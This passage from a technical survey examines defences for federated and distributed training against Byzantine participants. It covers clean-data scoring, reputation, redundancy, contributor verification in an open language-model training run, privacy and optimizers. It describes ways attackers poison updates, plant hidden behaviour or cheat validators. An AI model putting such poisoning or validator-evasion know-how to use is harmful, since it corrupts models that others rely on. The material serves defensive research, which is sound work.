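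Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare directions instead. The server computes its own update $g_0$ on the clean data and gives each participant a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average:

$$c_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\Big), \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sum_j c_j}\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i .$$

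Every update that receives weight points at least partly along $g_0$, so $R$ does too. A small enough step along $R$ therefore lowers the clean loss, no matter how many participants are Byzantine.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine the two ideas. They call the clean loss a trial function. If $\Delta_i = \hat L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta - \gamma g_i)$ is the fall in clean loss, participant $i$ has the weight

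$$w_i^t = (1-\lambda)\,w_i^{t-1} + \lambda\,\frac{\max(\Delta_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\Delta_j, 0)},$$

and the server ignores any update that would raise the clean loss in the current round. The memory, controlled by $\lambda$, keeps an honest participant from losing all its weight because of one unlucky batch.

Suppose six participants train a model with two parameters, currently at $\theta = (1, 0)$, and the clean loss is $\frac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$. Two honest participants send $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, which average $(0.8, 0)$. Three Byzantine participants send $(-10, 0)$ and a fourth sends $(6, 8)$. The step size is 0.1 and $\rho = 0.0005$, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. Each honest update lowers the clean loss by 0.075, while $(6, 8)$ lowers it by 0.1 because it is ten times as long. After the length penalty, each honest update scores 0.0745 and $(6, 8)$ scores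 only 0.05. The table shows the server's combined update. Its last column assumes that the clean data contain no cases that depend on the second parameter, so the clean loss is only $\frac12\theta_1^2$.

| Rule | Clean data cover both parameters | Clean data cover only the first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $(-3.7, 1.3)$ | $(-3.7, 1.3)$ |
| Median | $(-4.6, 0)$ | $(-4.6, 0)$ |
| Zeno, $b = 4$ | $(0.8, 0)$ | $(3.4, 4.3)$ or $(3.4, 3.7)$ |
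| FLTrust | $(0.75, 0.22)$ | $(0.75, 0.22)$ |
| Trial function, first round, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $(2.1, 2.3)$ | $(2.9, 3.6)$ |

The mean and the median move the first parameter the wrong way, and the three rules that use clean data move it the right way. But in the last column, Zeno ranks $(6, 8)$ first. The clean loss does not reflect that update's effect on the second parameter, which might be the one that recognises a rare fracture. FLTrust rescales the update, which limits the damage but does not remove it.

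### Results with a dishonest majority

Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 12 of which sent reversed gradients. Zeno was the only aggregation rule tested that did not break down. It scored updates on only four images at a time, which took the server less computation than a worker needed for its batch of 100.

FLTrust used 100 clean examples in most of its tests. On handwritten digits spread unevenly over 100 participants, its accuracy stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack, even when 90 percent of the participants used published attacks. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack against their own rule in which the attacker knows all the updates. On six datasets, FLTrust withstood this attack with up to roughly 40 to 60 percent malicious participants.

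A server with clean data could also ignore the participants and train on that data alone. On the digits, this gave an error rate of 21 percent, compared with 5 percent for FLTrust. The server's hundred examples were too few to train a good model, but enough for FLTrust to recognise bad updates.

Molodtsov and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, six of whom reversed their gradients, and 500 clean images. Their method reached 84.6 percent accuracy, Zeno 41 percent and FLTrust 10 percent, which is no better than guessing. Part of the gap arose because Zeno dropped only three updates although six were false, which violates its condition $b \ge f$. In a second test on electrocardiograms (heart recordings) from five hospitals, Zeno came close to their method once it dropped three of the five updates. When four of the five hospitals attacked, Zeno had the higher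 F1 score (0.73 against 0.68), a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The main advantage of the trial function is therefore that nobody has to guess the number of Byzantine participants.

FLTrust's failure is harder to explain. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute it to a reliance on an honest majority, but the method weights participants only against the server's own update, so a reversed gradient should get a weight of zero. A likelier cause is that each participant trained for a full pass over 5,000 images before reporting, whereas participants in FLTrust's original tests took a single step. The server's update on 500 images may have been a poor guide to the direction of these longer runs.

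The theory is weaker than these results. Molodtsov and colleagues found an error in Zeno's convergence proof. The server chooses updates that do well on a clean batch, and the proof then treats the same batch as an unbiased measure of their quality. This is like taking the top mark on a test as that student's true ability. Xie and colleagues had concluded from the proof that one clean example per round would be enough, but only experiments now support that conclusion.

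FLTrust's guarantee holds for any number of malicious participants, but it assumes strongly convex losses and identically distributed data. The error bound also grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of clean examples. With a million parameters and 100 clean examples, this factor is 100, so the bound is too loose to be useful for neural networks.

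For the trial function, with a convex clean loss and at least $h$ honest participants in every round, the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{4n}{\lambda h}\cdot\frac{\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + 6L\gamma\sigma^2 + 3\delta + 4\zeta(N).$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap in clean loss, $\delta$ bounds the distance between any honest participant's gradient and the overall one, and $\zeta(N)$ is the error from having only $N$ clean examples, which shrinks roughly like $1/N$. The first term is ten times as large when one participant in ten is honest as when all ten are. The term $3\delta$ stays the same however small the Byzantine share is. If one participant in a thousand is Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a much better guarantee, because its error from differences between participants' data is proportional to $f/n$. Clean data are most useful when honest participants may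 be a minority.

The AutoBANT variant drops the convexity assumption. In each round, the server searches for the participant weights that most reduce the loss on clean data. The result depends more on the clean set, so with 100 clean images AutoBANT failed to converge, while the basic method remained stable. Under one attack, accuracy fell from 83 percent with 60 search steps to 72 percent with 75, because the weights began to concentrate on a single participant.

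### When the clean data are unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of drawing too many of the 100 clean examples from one class. On CIFAR-10, an even sample has 10 percent of its images in each class.

| Share of clean images from one class | FLTrust's error, no attack | FLTrust's error, attack designed against it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
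| 80% | 90% | 90% |

An error of 90 percent is no better than random guessing. At 60 percent, the model is almost as good as before until somebody attacks, so an operator who tests only without an attack would miss the problem. At 80 percent, the defence destroys the model even without an attack.

A moderate mismatch between the server's clean data and the participants' data can be harmless. In the electrocardiogram test, the server's 100 clean recordings came from a public collection outside the five hospitals, and the trial function still worked under every attack.

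In the twelve-hospital example, a university that labels only adult X-rays would probably give the children's hospital a low weight, and it could not detect an attack that harms only children's results. The clean set should therefore contain every type of case that the hospitals care about, including the rare fracture. The hospitals are cooperating because no one else has enough of these cases, so the university may struggle to collect them. The labels must also be right. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the clean data, but checking 100 examples by hand takes little work.

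### Reputation from past rounds

A check on clean data evaluates the current update, so the guarantees of Zeno and the trial function hold even if different participants misbehave in each round. Reputation systems instead use judgements from earlier rounds, which helps only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour.

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, gives every participant a trust score that multiplies its influence. After each round the score changes according to

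$$\text{trust}_i \leftarrow \text{trust}_i\,(1 - \lambda A_i + \eta C_i),$$

where $A_i$ measures how suspicious the update is, $C_i$ measures its contribution, and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are settings. One of the signals behind $A_i$ is how closely the update agrees with the current shared model. But the trust scores determined that model in earlier rounds, so a participant may earn trust by agreeing with a model that untrustworthy participants have shaped.

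Suppose six participants always send 1 and five always send $-1$. All start with equal trust, and in each round the server multiplies a participant's trust by 1.1 if its value has the same sign as the trust-weighted average, and by 0.9 otherwise. The six start with 55 percent of the total trust. They have 90 percent after ten rounds and 98.5 percent after twenty. If the six are Byzantine, the system has given a narrow majority almost complete control. Such a scheme adds no evidence about who is honest, and its later rounds are trustworthy only if its early ones are.

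Palit's system also uses the effect of each update on a small validation set, which partly avoids the circularity. A learned controller then raises, lowers or keeps each trust score. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, 20 percent of them malicious, the controller reached 61 percent accuracy, but the hidden behaviour the attackers planted still worked 41 percent of the time. The trust scores barely separated malicious from honest participants. Their ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious participant ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, was 0.53, where chance is 0.5.

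A participant can also behave well until it has a good reputation and then attack. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that the memory in their weights lets Byzantine participants keep influence they earned earlier. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a participant with a weight of 0.4 keeps a weight of at least 0.2 in the next round if its update lowers the clean loss even slightly. Ignoring updates that raise the clean loss prevents the worst abuse, but not harm that doesn't show up on the clean data. Reputations based on counts of good and bad reports react more slowly, as do the running totals of trust observations.

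Without a server, each node has to judge its neighbours itself, using its own data in place of the clean set. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026), nodes exchange predictions instead of models. Every node sets aside some of its labelled examples, asks its neighbours to classify them, and learns how much weight to give each neighbour's answers. One node with seven neighbours put most of the weight on two of them and reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent alone. Nodes cannot train on the examples they set aside, which is a serious drawback when labelled data are scarce.

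The theory behind this method covers neighbours that are weak or have different data, but not malicious ones. A malicious neighbour could answer well while the node is learning the weights, then badly once the node relies on those weights. Judging neighbours by their similarity to one's own model is also circular, as Palit's signal is, though on a smaller scale. If an attacker has slowly pulled a node's model off course, the node will favour neighbours whose models have moved in the same direction.

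### False reports about the network

In a network whose links change, nodes also depend on one another for information about who is connected to whom. For example, they need to know the nearby links to relay values over several hops. A Byzantine node can hide honest neighbours or invent links, so it can influence whom others learn from even before it sends a model.

Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, note that exact knowledge of the whole network requires a connectivity of at least $2f+1$, the same level that Dolev found for agreement. Sparse networks of phones or wearable sensors rarely reach it, so in their protocol, DMTT, each node builds a map with a confidence level for every link. Nodes sign their reports, and a node believes a link only if enough witnesses support it. Each node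 also rates how reliably every other node reports links, separately from its judgement of that node's model.

A node can check part of another node's list of neighbours on its own. If node $j$ has just delivered a message to node $i$, then $j$'s list must include $i$. But the check covers only links to the node that performs it. Two Byzantine nodes can both claim a link between themselves, and no honest node can disprove it.

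Vaishnav and colleagues tested DMTT with 100 simulated mobile devices that classify human activities from wearable-sensor data. With 10 to 80 percent of the devices Byzantine, honest devices gave no weight to Byzantine models and stayed above 86 percent accuracy on one dataset and 82 percent on the other. Plain averaging fell to chance accuracy. At the highest Byzantine shares, however, DMTT was only about as accurate as training alone, so most of that accuracy came from each device's own data.

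The lie in these tests was also easy to catch, because Byzantine devices listed only one another as neighbours and so failed the self-inclusion check in every round. A device that always listed the recipient would pass that check, and the recipient would need witnesses to expose any other false links. DMTT also assumes that identities are permanent and that the same devices stay Byzantine. In a Sybil attack, an attacker who can register new identities could discard a bad reputation or supply its own witnesses.

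### Giving several participants the same work

If the server can hand out the data, it doesn't have to judge which participants are honest. It can give each task to $2f+1$ participants, so that honest answers outnumber false ones even if $f$ participants are Byzantine. A message needs $2f+1$ separate paths to get past $f$ Byzantine nodes for the same reason. Blanchard and colleagues rejected having every machine compute the same update, because that would leave no work to distribute, but the server needs only $2f+1$ copies of each task.

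Suppose 15 machines work on 15 batches of data and up to two machines are Byzantine. The server forms three groups of five and gives each group five of the batches. Every machine computes the gradients of all five of its group's batches and sends their sum. At least three of the five sums in each group are correct and identical. The server takes the majority answer from each group, adds the three, and divides by 15. This gives exactly the average that 15 honest machines would have produced, whatever the noise or the number of parameters. DRACO, a 2018 method, uses coding theory to organise such redundancy so that each machine still sends only one vector per round. Xie and colleagues mention it as an alternative to robust aggregation.

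This makes every machine do five times the work. If faults are rare, the server can begin with $f+1$ copies, three in this example. At least one copy is honest, so the copies cannot all agree on a false answer, and the server requests two more only when the answers differ. The vote then also shows which machine was wrong, so the server can exclude it. A data centre that expects one defective chip would still do all the work twice, which takes far more computation than the trimmed mean.

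Repetition requires an honest server, participants who are allowed to see the same data, and honest machines that return the same numbers for the same task. The second requirement rules out the hospitals. Graphics processors often give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the server has to accept small differences, and a Byzantine participant can hide an error within that tolerance.

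### Training runs open to strangers

Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, avoided most of these problems by computing all updates on trusted central machines, which made robust aggregation of gradients unnecessary. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to improve a 32-billion-parameter language model. The model attempted problems, and training reinforced the attempts that earned a reward. Anyone could contribute a GPU to generate attempts.

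The operators check the contributed text mainly by recomputation. While generating an answer, a contributor's machine records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1 percent. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the model and compares its own fingerprints with the recorded ones. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The comparison tolerates small differences between processors but reliably detects a compressed or altered model.

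Other checks cover shortcuts that recomputation would miss:

- Contributors might stop early to save computation. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- Contributors might write the text with a small model and use the large one only for the fingerprints. Too many tokens would then be unlikely under the large model, and the validator looks for this pattern.
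- Contributors might pick easy problems. A formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions fixes which problems each one gets.

The validator can also check a random sample of submissions and rely on financial incentives to discourage cheating in the rest. Contributors earn rewards for valid batches and face penalties for invalid ones, without knowing which ones the validator will check. Suppose a batch earns a reward $R$ and costs $C$ to produce honestly, faking it costs nothing, and the validator checks a share $p$ of batches. Honesty pays better if $p(R + P) > C$, where $P$ is the penalty. With $C = 0.8R$ and one batch in ten checked, the penalty must exceed seven times the reward. A newcomer with no deposit or unpaid earnings has nothing to forfeit, and can return under another name. Financial incentives also do little to deter someone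 who wants to damage the model and does not care about the money.

In this run, contributors' machines execute the tests that decide whether generated code is correct, and the only checks on reported rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues list are that they lie within set bounds. A contributor could therefore run the model faithfully and report a wrong answer as right. It could also generate several answers to the same problem and submit the one it prefers, since each is a genuine output of the model. Contributors, in turn, have to trust the operators' validators, training machines and download servers.

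Pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is harder to protect this way. Recomputing a gradient takes about as much work as computing it, so there is no equivalent of the quick fingerprint check. The Covenant run, where strangers computed the updates, depends on trusting the validator's scores and on aggregating scaled updates. Scaling limits the size of a false update but not its direction, and a score measures whether an update looks useful to the validator, not whether the participant computed it from the agreed data. An update that helps on everything the validator tests and does harm elsewhere could get past both defences.

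## Sampling, privacy and large-model optimizers

Most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that every participant reports in every round, that the server can read each update, and that the server then takes a plain gradient step. Many real systems break at least one of these assumptions. Systems that train on phones sample a few devices at a time, hospitals may refuse to reveal their updates, and developers of large models use optimizers that transform the gradient before each step.

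### When the sample has a dishonest majority

Suppose 30 of 150 participants are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random in each round. The chance that exactly $x$ of the ten are Byzantine is

$$P(x) = \binom{30}{x}\binom{120}{10-x}\Big/\binom{150}{10}.$$

Summing from $x = 6$ to $10$ gives a 0.47 percent chance of a Byzantine majority in any one round, and about a 90 percent chance of at least one such round in 500. Samples with five Byzantine participants are just as dangerous, because no rule works when half the updates are false. On average, about 14 of the 500 rounds will have five or more. Unless something limits the step size, a single one of these rounds can destroy the model, even though 80 percent of the population is honest.

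Sampling 30 participants instead of ten lowers the chance of a bad round to about 1.3 percent for the whole run. This agrees with an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, which trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 500 rounds with the same 150 participants, 30 of them Byzantine. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30. The paper also proves that the server can keep an honest majority in all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $p$, if the sample size is at least

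$$\left\lceil \frac{2\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{\ln\big(1/(4\delta(1-\delta))\big)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad \delta = \frac{f}{n}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$, 500 rounds and 99 percent confidence, this gives 57 participants. The formula is conservative for a population of 150, but it does not depend on population size, so 57 phones out of a million would also be enough.

An honest majority still leaves a large error, because the operator must set the aggregation rule for the worst sample of the run. With 15 Byzantine participants out of 150, the formula gives a sample of 26, which contains 2.6 Byzantine participants on average. To cover the worst round, the rule has to tolerate 11. A trimmed mean then averages only four of the 26 values for each parameter, and the lowest possible robustness coefficient $\kappa$ rises to 2.75, from 0.125 when everyone participates. Larger samples reduce this error,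 but with diminishing returns. For 1,000 participants, 200 of them Byzantine, and 500 rounds, a sample of 186 is enough to bring the error to the best possible order.

### Remembering the absent, or limiting each step

A server can avoid dishonest majorities by keeping the latest momentum vector of every participant. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes DeMoA, in which the server applies the robust rule to the fresh vectors of the sampled participants together with the stored vectors of everyone else. The Byzantine share in every round then equals that of the whole population. The server shrinks each stored vector a little every round, so old gradients fade at the rate they would under ordinary momentum.

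Otsuka and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, sampling each participant with probability 0.1. Two methods that applied a robust rule only to the sampled updates collapsed in the first epoch. DeMoA kept training and reached the highest accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules. The theory allows far fewer Byzantine participants than the experiment had, about one in 540 at this sampling rate with a typical rule, even without noise or differences in steepness. It also assumes that everyone takes part in the first round.

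DeMoA sends no extra messages, but storing a million-parameter vector for each of a million phones takes 4 terabytes of memory. The server must also hold each participant's individual vector, so DeMoA can't be used where updates must stay private.

In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) instead limit the damage one bad round can do. They start from the variance-reduction method of Gorbunov and colleagues, in which participants mostly send only the change in their gradients since the last step. If the gradient of each example changes at a rate of at most $L$, an honest change cannot exceed $L$ times the distance the model has just moved. The server therefore clips every change to twice that length. With $L = 10$ and a step of length 0.01, honest changes are at most 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The method converges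 even if the server samples a single participant per round, who may be Byzantine.

In a test with 15 honest and five Byzantine participants, the server sampled four at a time, so Byzantine participants made up most of the sample in about one round in 31. An attack that acted only in those rounds kept the unclipped method at its starting point, while the clipped version converged to the exact solution. All participants held the same data, which is the easiest case.

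Like the method it builds on, the clipped version needs occasional large rounds with exact gradients. With 30 Byzantine participants out of 150, such a round needs more than 60 participants to guarantee an honest majority. When participants' data differ, the error bound is divided by the probability of a large round, so making one round in 100 large multiplies the bound by 100. Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a version for ordinary momentum methods that avoids the large rounds, but they have not proved that it converges.

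### Several steps before reporting

Worker momentum helps little if a phone takes part only once or twice. The local steps that participants in federated learning take before they report partly make up for this. After $K$ local steps, an update is roughly an average of $K$ gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* proves that the permanent error is then of order

$$\kappa\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\Big),$$

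where $\sigma^2$ is the noise of one gradient and $G^2$ the difference between participants' data. Sixteen local steps reduce the noise term as much as a batch 16 times as large, but they do nothing about $G^2$. The step size has to shrink in proportion to $1/K$, or participants drift towards the best model for their own data. In the paper's tests with 5 to 35 local steps, taking more steps raised accuracy under the stronger attacks.

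### Hiding updates from the server

Updates can reveal the data behind them, sometimes enough for a curious server to reconstruct individual records. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. One method uses secret sharing. Suppose two hospitals hold the values 3 and 5. The first picks a random slope, say 2, and hands out points on the line $3 + 2x$, while the second does the same with $5 + 4x$. One helper receives the values at $x = 1$, which are 5 and 9, and reports their sum, 14. Another receives the values at $x = 2$ and reports 20. The line through $(1, 14)$ and $(2, 20)$ equals 8 at $x = 0$, which is the total. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, so that a single helper's points reveal nothing about either value.

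One false update can control a sum, so robust rules have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. One compromise is to show the server only the distances between updates, which are all that Krum, Multi-Krum and nearest neighbor mixing need to choose among them. Helpers compute shares of the squared distances without seeing the updates, and the server reconstructs the distances. BREA does this for Multi-Krum, and *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) extends it to nearest neighbor mixing, which works better when participants' data differ.

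If $b$ participants are Byzantine and up to $z$ others pool what they have received to spy, Egger and Bitar's protocol requires $n > \max\{3b,\ 2(z+b)\}$. Twelve hospitals with two Byzantine members could withstand three spies. But the distances between updates still reveal how all the updates are positioned relative to one another, so the server would learn that one hospital, perhaps the children's hospital, is unlike the rest.

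Communication is the main overhead. Each participant sends shares of its whole update to all the others, so its traffic in BREA grows with $dn$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With mixing, it grows with $dn^2$. The table shows the resulting traffic for twelve hospitals and a model with a million parameters, at 4 bytes per number and ignoring constant factors.

| Method | What the server learns | Traffic per hospital and round |
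|---|---|---|
| No protection | every update | 4 MB |
| Noise added to each update | noisy updates | 4 MB |
| BREA | distances and the final sum | 48 MB |
| Mixing, Egger and Bitar | distances before and after mixing, and the final result | 576 MB |
| Mixing with 64 slopes per hospital | the same | 0.04 MB |

ByzSecAgg, another scheme for Multi-Krum, reduces BREA's traffic by splitting each update into pieces, but it could not split them at all with three spies and two Byzantine hospitals out of twelve. ByITFL hides the distances too, but it requires clean public data on the server, and its traffic per participant grows at least with the cube of $n$.

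In the last row of the table, each participant measures how steeply its loss rises along a few random directions that everyone shares, and sends only those slopes instead of a gradient. Egger and Bitar fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter language model this way with five slopes per round, about 71 million times fewer numbers than a full gradient. Five slopes carry very little information about so many parameters, and the run took 20,000 rounds. It started from a model that already worked well, so it does not show that slopes are enough to train a large model from scratch.

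### The cost of adding noise

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the final model can still reveal training records. Differential privacy limits this leak by requiring that changing one record multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a tiny allowed exception. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. If participants do not trust the server, each has to add random noise to its own messages, which makes honest messages vary more and a Byzantine participant's messages harder to detect.

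Worker momentum cannot average away the noise added for privacy as it does sampling noise. To keep the total privacy loss fixed over $T$ rounds, the variance of the noise in each round has to grow in proportion to $T$, which cancels the gain from averaging.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that, if each participant holds $m$ records, the error of any private and robust method is at least of the order

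$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f G^2\right).$$

The first term is the error that privacy adds without Byzantine participants, and the last is the error that Byzantine participants add without privacy. The middle term appears only when a method must provide both privacy and robustness. It is $f/d$ times the first, so it is negligible with two Byzantine hospitals and a million parameters. Holding ten times as many records makes both privacy terms 100 times smaller.

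That small middle term depends on the choice of rule. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the proven error has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term, which makes that term $f$ times the first. Allouah and colleagues therefore designed a rule that averages the group of $n - f$ updates whose largest variance in any single direction is smallest. Independent noise spreads over many directions, so with ten honest hospitals and a large model, the variance in any one direction is only about a ninth of the total. The rule needs no extra messages, but it has to examine every group. This is feasible for twelve hospitals with $f = 2$, which have only 66 groups, but not for 100 participants with $f = 10$.

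The lower bound holds only for very strict privacy. For twelve hospitals with 10,000 records each, it requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.017, so one X-ray may change the probability of any outcome by at most 1.7 percent. The conflict between privacy and robustness also arises only if participants don't trust the server. If they trust it with their data, the server can add noise once at the end. Earlier work showed that privacy and robustness then reinforce each other, since a method whose output barely changes with one record also changes little with a few false ones.

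### Comparing the updates of a large model

Computing all pairwise distances takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, each with a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for every parameter, or about $1.5\,n^2 d$ operations. For 100 participants and a model with 72 billion parameters, the size of the Covenant model, this is about $10^{15}$ operations. A current data-centre GPU can do that in about a second.

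Moving the data takes far longer. At 4 bytes per parameter, the 100 updates total 29 terabytes, which would take about 38 minutes to reach a single server over a 100-gigabit connection. Plain averaging avoids this bottleneck because machines can combine updates into partial sums on the way, but a robust rule has to compare the individual updates, which can't be recovered from a partial sum.

Squared distances are also sums over the parameters, so the operator can split the work across machines. If each of 100 machines handles one hundredth of the parameters, it receives 100 slices, or 288 gigabytes in total, about as much as one full update. The machines then exchange only their partial distances. This makes the traffic similar to that of ordinary distributed averaging, but the machines must handle their slices honestly, because a Byzantine participant among them could falsify every distance.

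### Accelerated methods

The number of communication rounds matters more as each round uses more resources. For strongly convex losses, gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number $L/\mu$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. Accelerated methods, which extrapolate from previous steps, need a number roughly proportional to its square root. With a condition number of 10,000, they need about 100 times fewer rounds.

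*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* shows how to carry this speed-up over to robust training. Its proofs treat the output of the robust rule as a gradient with a limited error:

$$\|R - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}\|^2 \le \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\,\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}\|^2 ,$$

where $B$ measures how much honest losses differ in steepness. Existing theory about inexact gradients then applies without any further reference to Byzantine participants. The accelerated method has a final error of the same order as plain gradient descent, but $\kappa B^2$ must be below about $1/\sqrt{L/\mu}$, or 0.01 in this example, instead of below 1. In the worst case, where $B^2$ is as large as the condition number, the tolerated Byzantine share falls from the order of one in 10,000 to one in a million.

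A server with a loss function similar to that of the honest participants can save rounds while giving up less tolerance than the accelerated methods do. The server might compute this substitute loss on its own clean data or on the data of one trusted participant. In each round, it takes a long step by minimising the substitute loss, corrected by the robustly aggregated gradient. The number of rounds then depends on how much the curvatures of the two losses differ. If each participant holds 10,000 examples from the same source, the method may need up to about 100 times fewer rounds than gradient descent. In tests on handwritten digits with a simple convex model, it tolerated about as many Byzantine participants as gradient descent, and more than the accelerated methods. None of these results covers neural networks.

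### Muon

Muon is an optimizer that has done well in training language models. It works on each weight matrix separately. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space along certain directions. Muon sets all the singular values of a weight matrix's momentum to 1, so that the step is equally large in every direction.

Muon's orthogonalization can magnify a small aggregation error. Suppose the honest average for a two-by-two matrix has 10 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Byzantine participants change the 0.01 to $-0.01$. A plain gradient step would barely change. Muon turns the honest matrix into one with 1 and 1 on the diagonal, and the corrupted matrix into one with 1 and $-1$. An error of 0.2 percent of the gradient's length has reversed one of the step's two diagonal entries, so a small distance between the aggregated and honest gradients no longer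 guarantees a small error in the step.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) solves this by measuring gradients in the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. A gradient's nuclear norm equals the fastest rate at which a step of this kind can lower the loss. In the example, the honest matrix gives a rate of $10 + 0.01 = 10.01$ and the corrupted step gives $10 - 0.01 = 9.99$. The reversed direction matters little because the loss is nearly flat there. In general, an aggregation error with nuclear norm $e$ reduces the rate by at most $2e$.

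In their algorithm, each participant sends its momentum, the server applies a robust rule, and Muon's step follows. The analysis assumes that the honest gradients lie on average within $\zeta + B\,\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}\|$ of their mean, with all lengths in the nuclear norm. Let $a$ be the rule's worst error divided by the average distance between two honest updates. For small steps, long runs and little remaining noise, the average gradient norm is then at most about

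$$\frac{4a\zeta}{1 - 4aB}, \qquad \text{provided } 4aB < 1 .$$

The weakness of this guarantee is that $a$ is never below one half. Suppose $n-1$ participants send 0 and one sends 1. The rule must return 0 because the participant that sent 1 may be Byzantine. If that participant is honest and one of the others is Byzantine, the honest average is $1/(n-1)$ and the average distance between honest updates is $2/(n-1)$, so the error is half that distance. The bound on the final error is therefore at least $2\zeta$ even with one Byzantine participant in a thousand, and $B$ must be below one half. Malinovsky and colleagues also prove a version based on squared distances, and they account for the approximation real systems use to compute Muon's step.

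One experiment trained an 11-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The server took the geometric median of small groups of updates. Without an attack, the model trained with the Muon optimizer reached 88.0 percent accuracy after 500 rounds. Under an attack that adapted to the current round, it reached 74.0 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for the next best optimizer, which uses only the sign of each momentum value. But accuracy on Muon's worst class fell to 25.1 percent.

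Much of Muon's lead comes from faster training. When Muon and a simpler method that rescales each matrix's momentum started from the same trained model, their accuracies were 91.4 and 90.8 percent without an attack. One strong attack reduced these to 85.0 and 82.4 percent, so Muon lost about two points less. Under another attack, the difference between their drops in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

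The aggregation rule still mattered. Against an attack chosen by testing candidates on the geometric median, plain averaging fell from 88.7 to 10.0 percent, and the geometric median from 88.1 to 36.5. Under the milder attacks, averaging had done as well as the geometric median or better. More momentum did not always help. Under the adaptive attack, Muon reached 73.4 percent without momentum, 82.7 with $\beta = 0.7$, 74.0 with $\beta = 0.9$ and 51.0 with $\beta = 0.97$.

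The language test used a 38-million-parameter model and simple children's stories, with seven honest and two Byzantine participants. Performance was measured in perplexity per byte, where lower is better and 1 is perfect. Muon scored 1.875 without an attack and at most 1.938 under the three attacks tested. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scored 2.268 and at most 2.358. The Covenant model is about 1,900 times as large, and the test does not show whether the same settings would work at that size.

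## Testing a defence before relying on it

Many guarantees for robust training are too loose to predict how a real neural network will behave, so researchers often rely on experiments to justify a defence, and the results depend heavily on the conditions they choose. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About half gave all participants similar data, about 40 percent used simple attacks such as random noise, and 30 percent relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to learn even under attack. Only 24 percent tested a large population from which the server samples a few participants per round, and only 4 percent reported results for individual participants.

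### What a test should vary and report

| What to vary or report | What a test can hide without it |
|---|---|
| The dishonest share, up to the point of failure | A collapse just above the share tested |
| How much honest participants' data differ | Honest updates that the rule discards as false |
| Crude attacks and one designed against this defence | A weakness that standard attacks miss |
| Accuracy when nobody attacks | A loss that honest participants bear in every run |
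| Several random seeds, with the spread of results | A ranking that is due to luck |
| More than small image datasets | Robustness that comes from an easy task |
| Accuracy for each class and each participant | Harm to a minority |

Papers commonly test defences with 20 percent of the participants malicious. Allouah and colleagues tried four rules, and all of them failed when the malicious share rose above 25 percent, so a test at 20 percent alone would have missed the failures.

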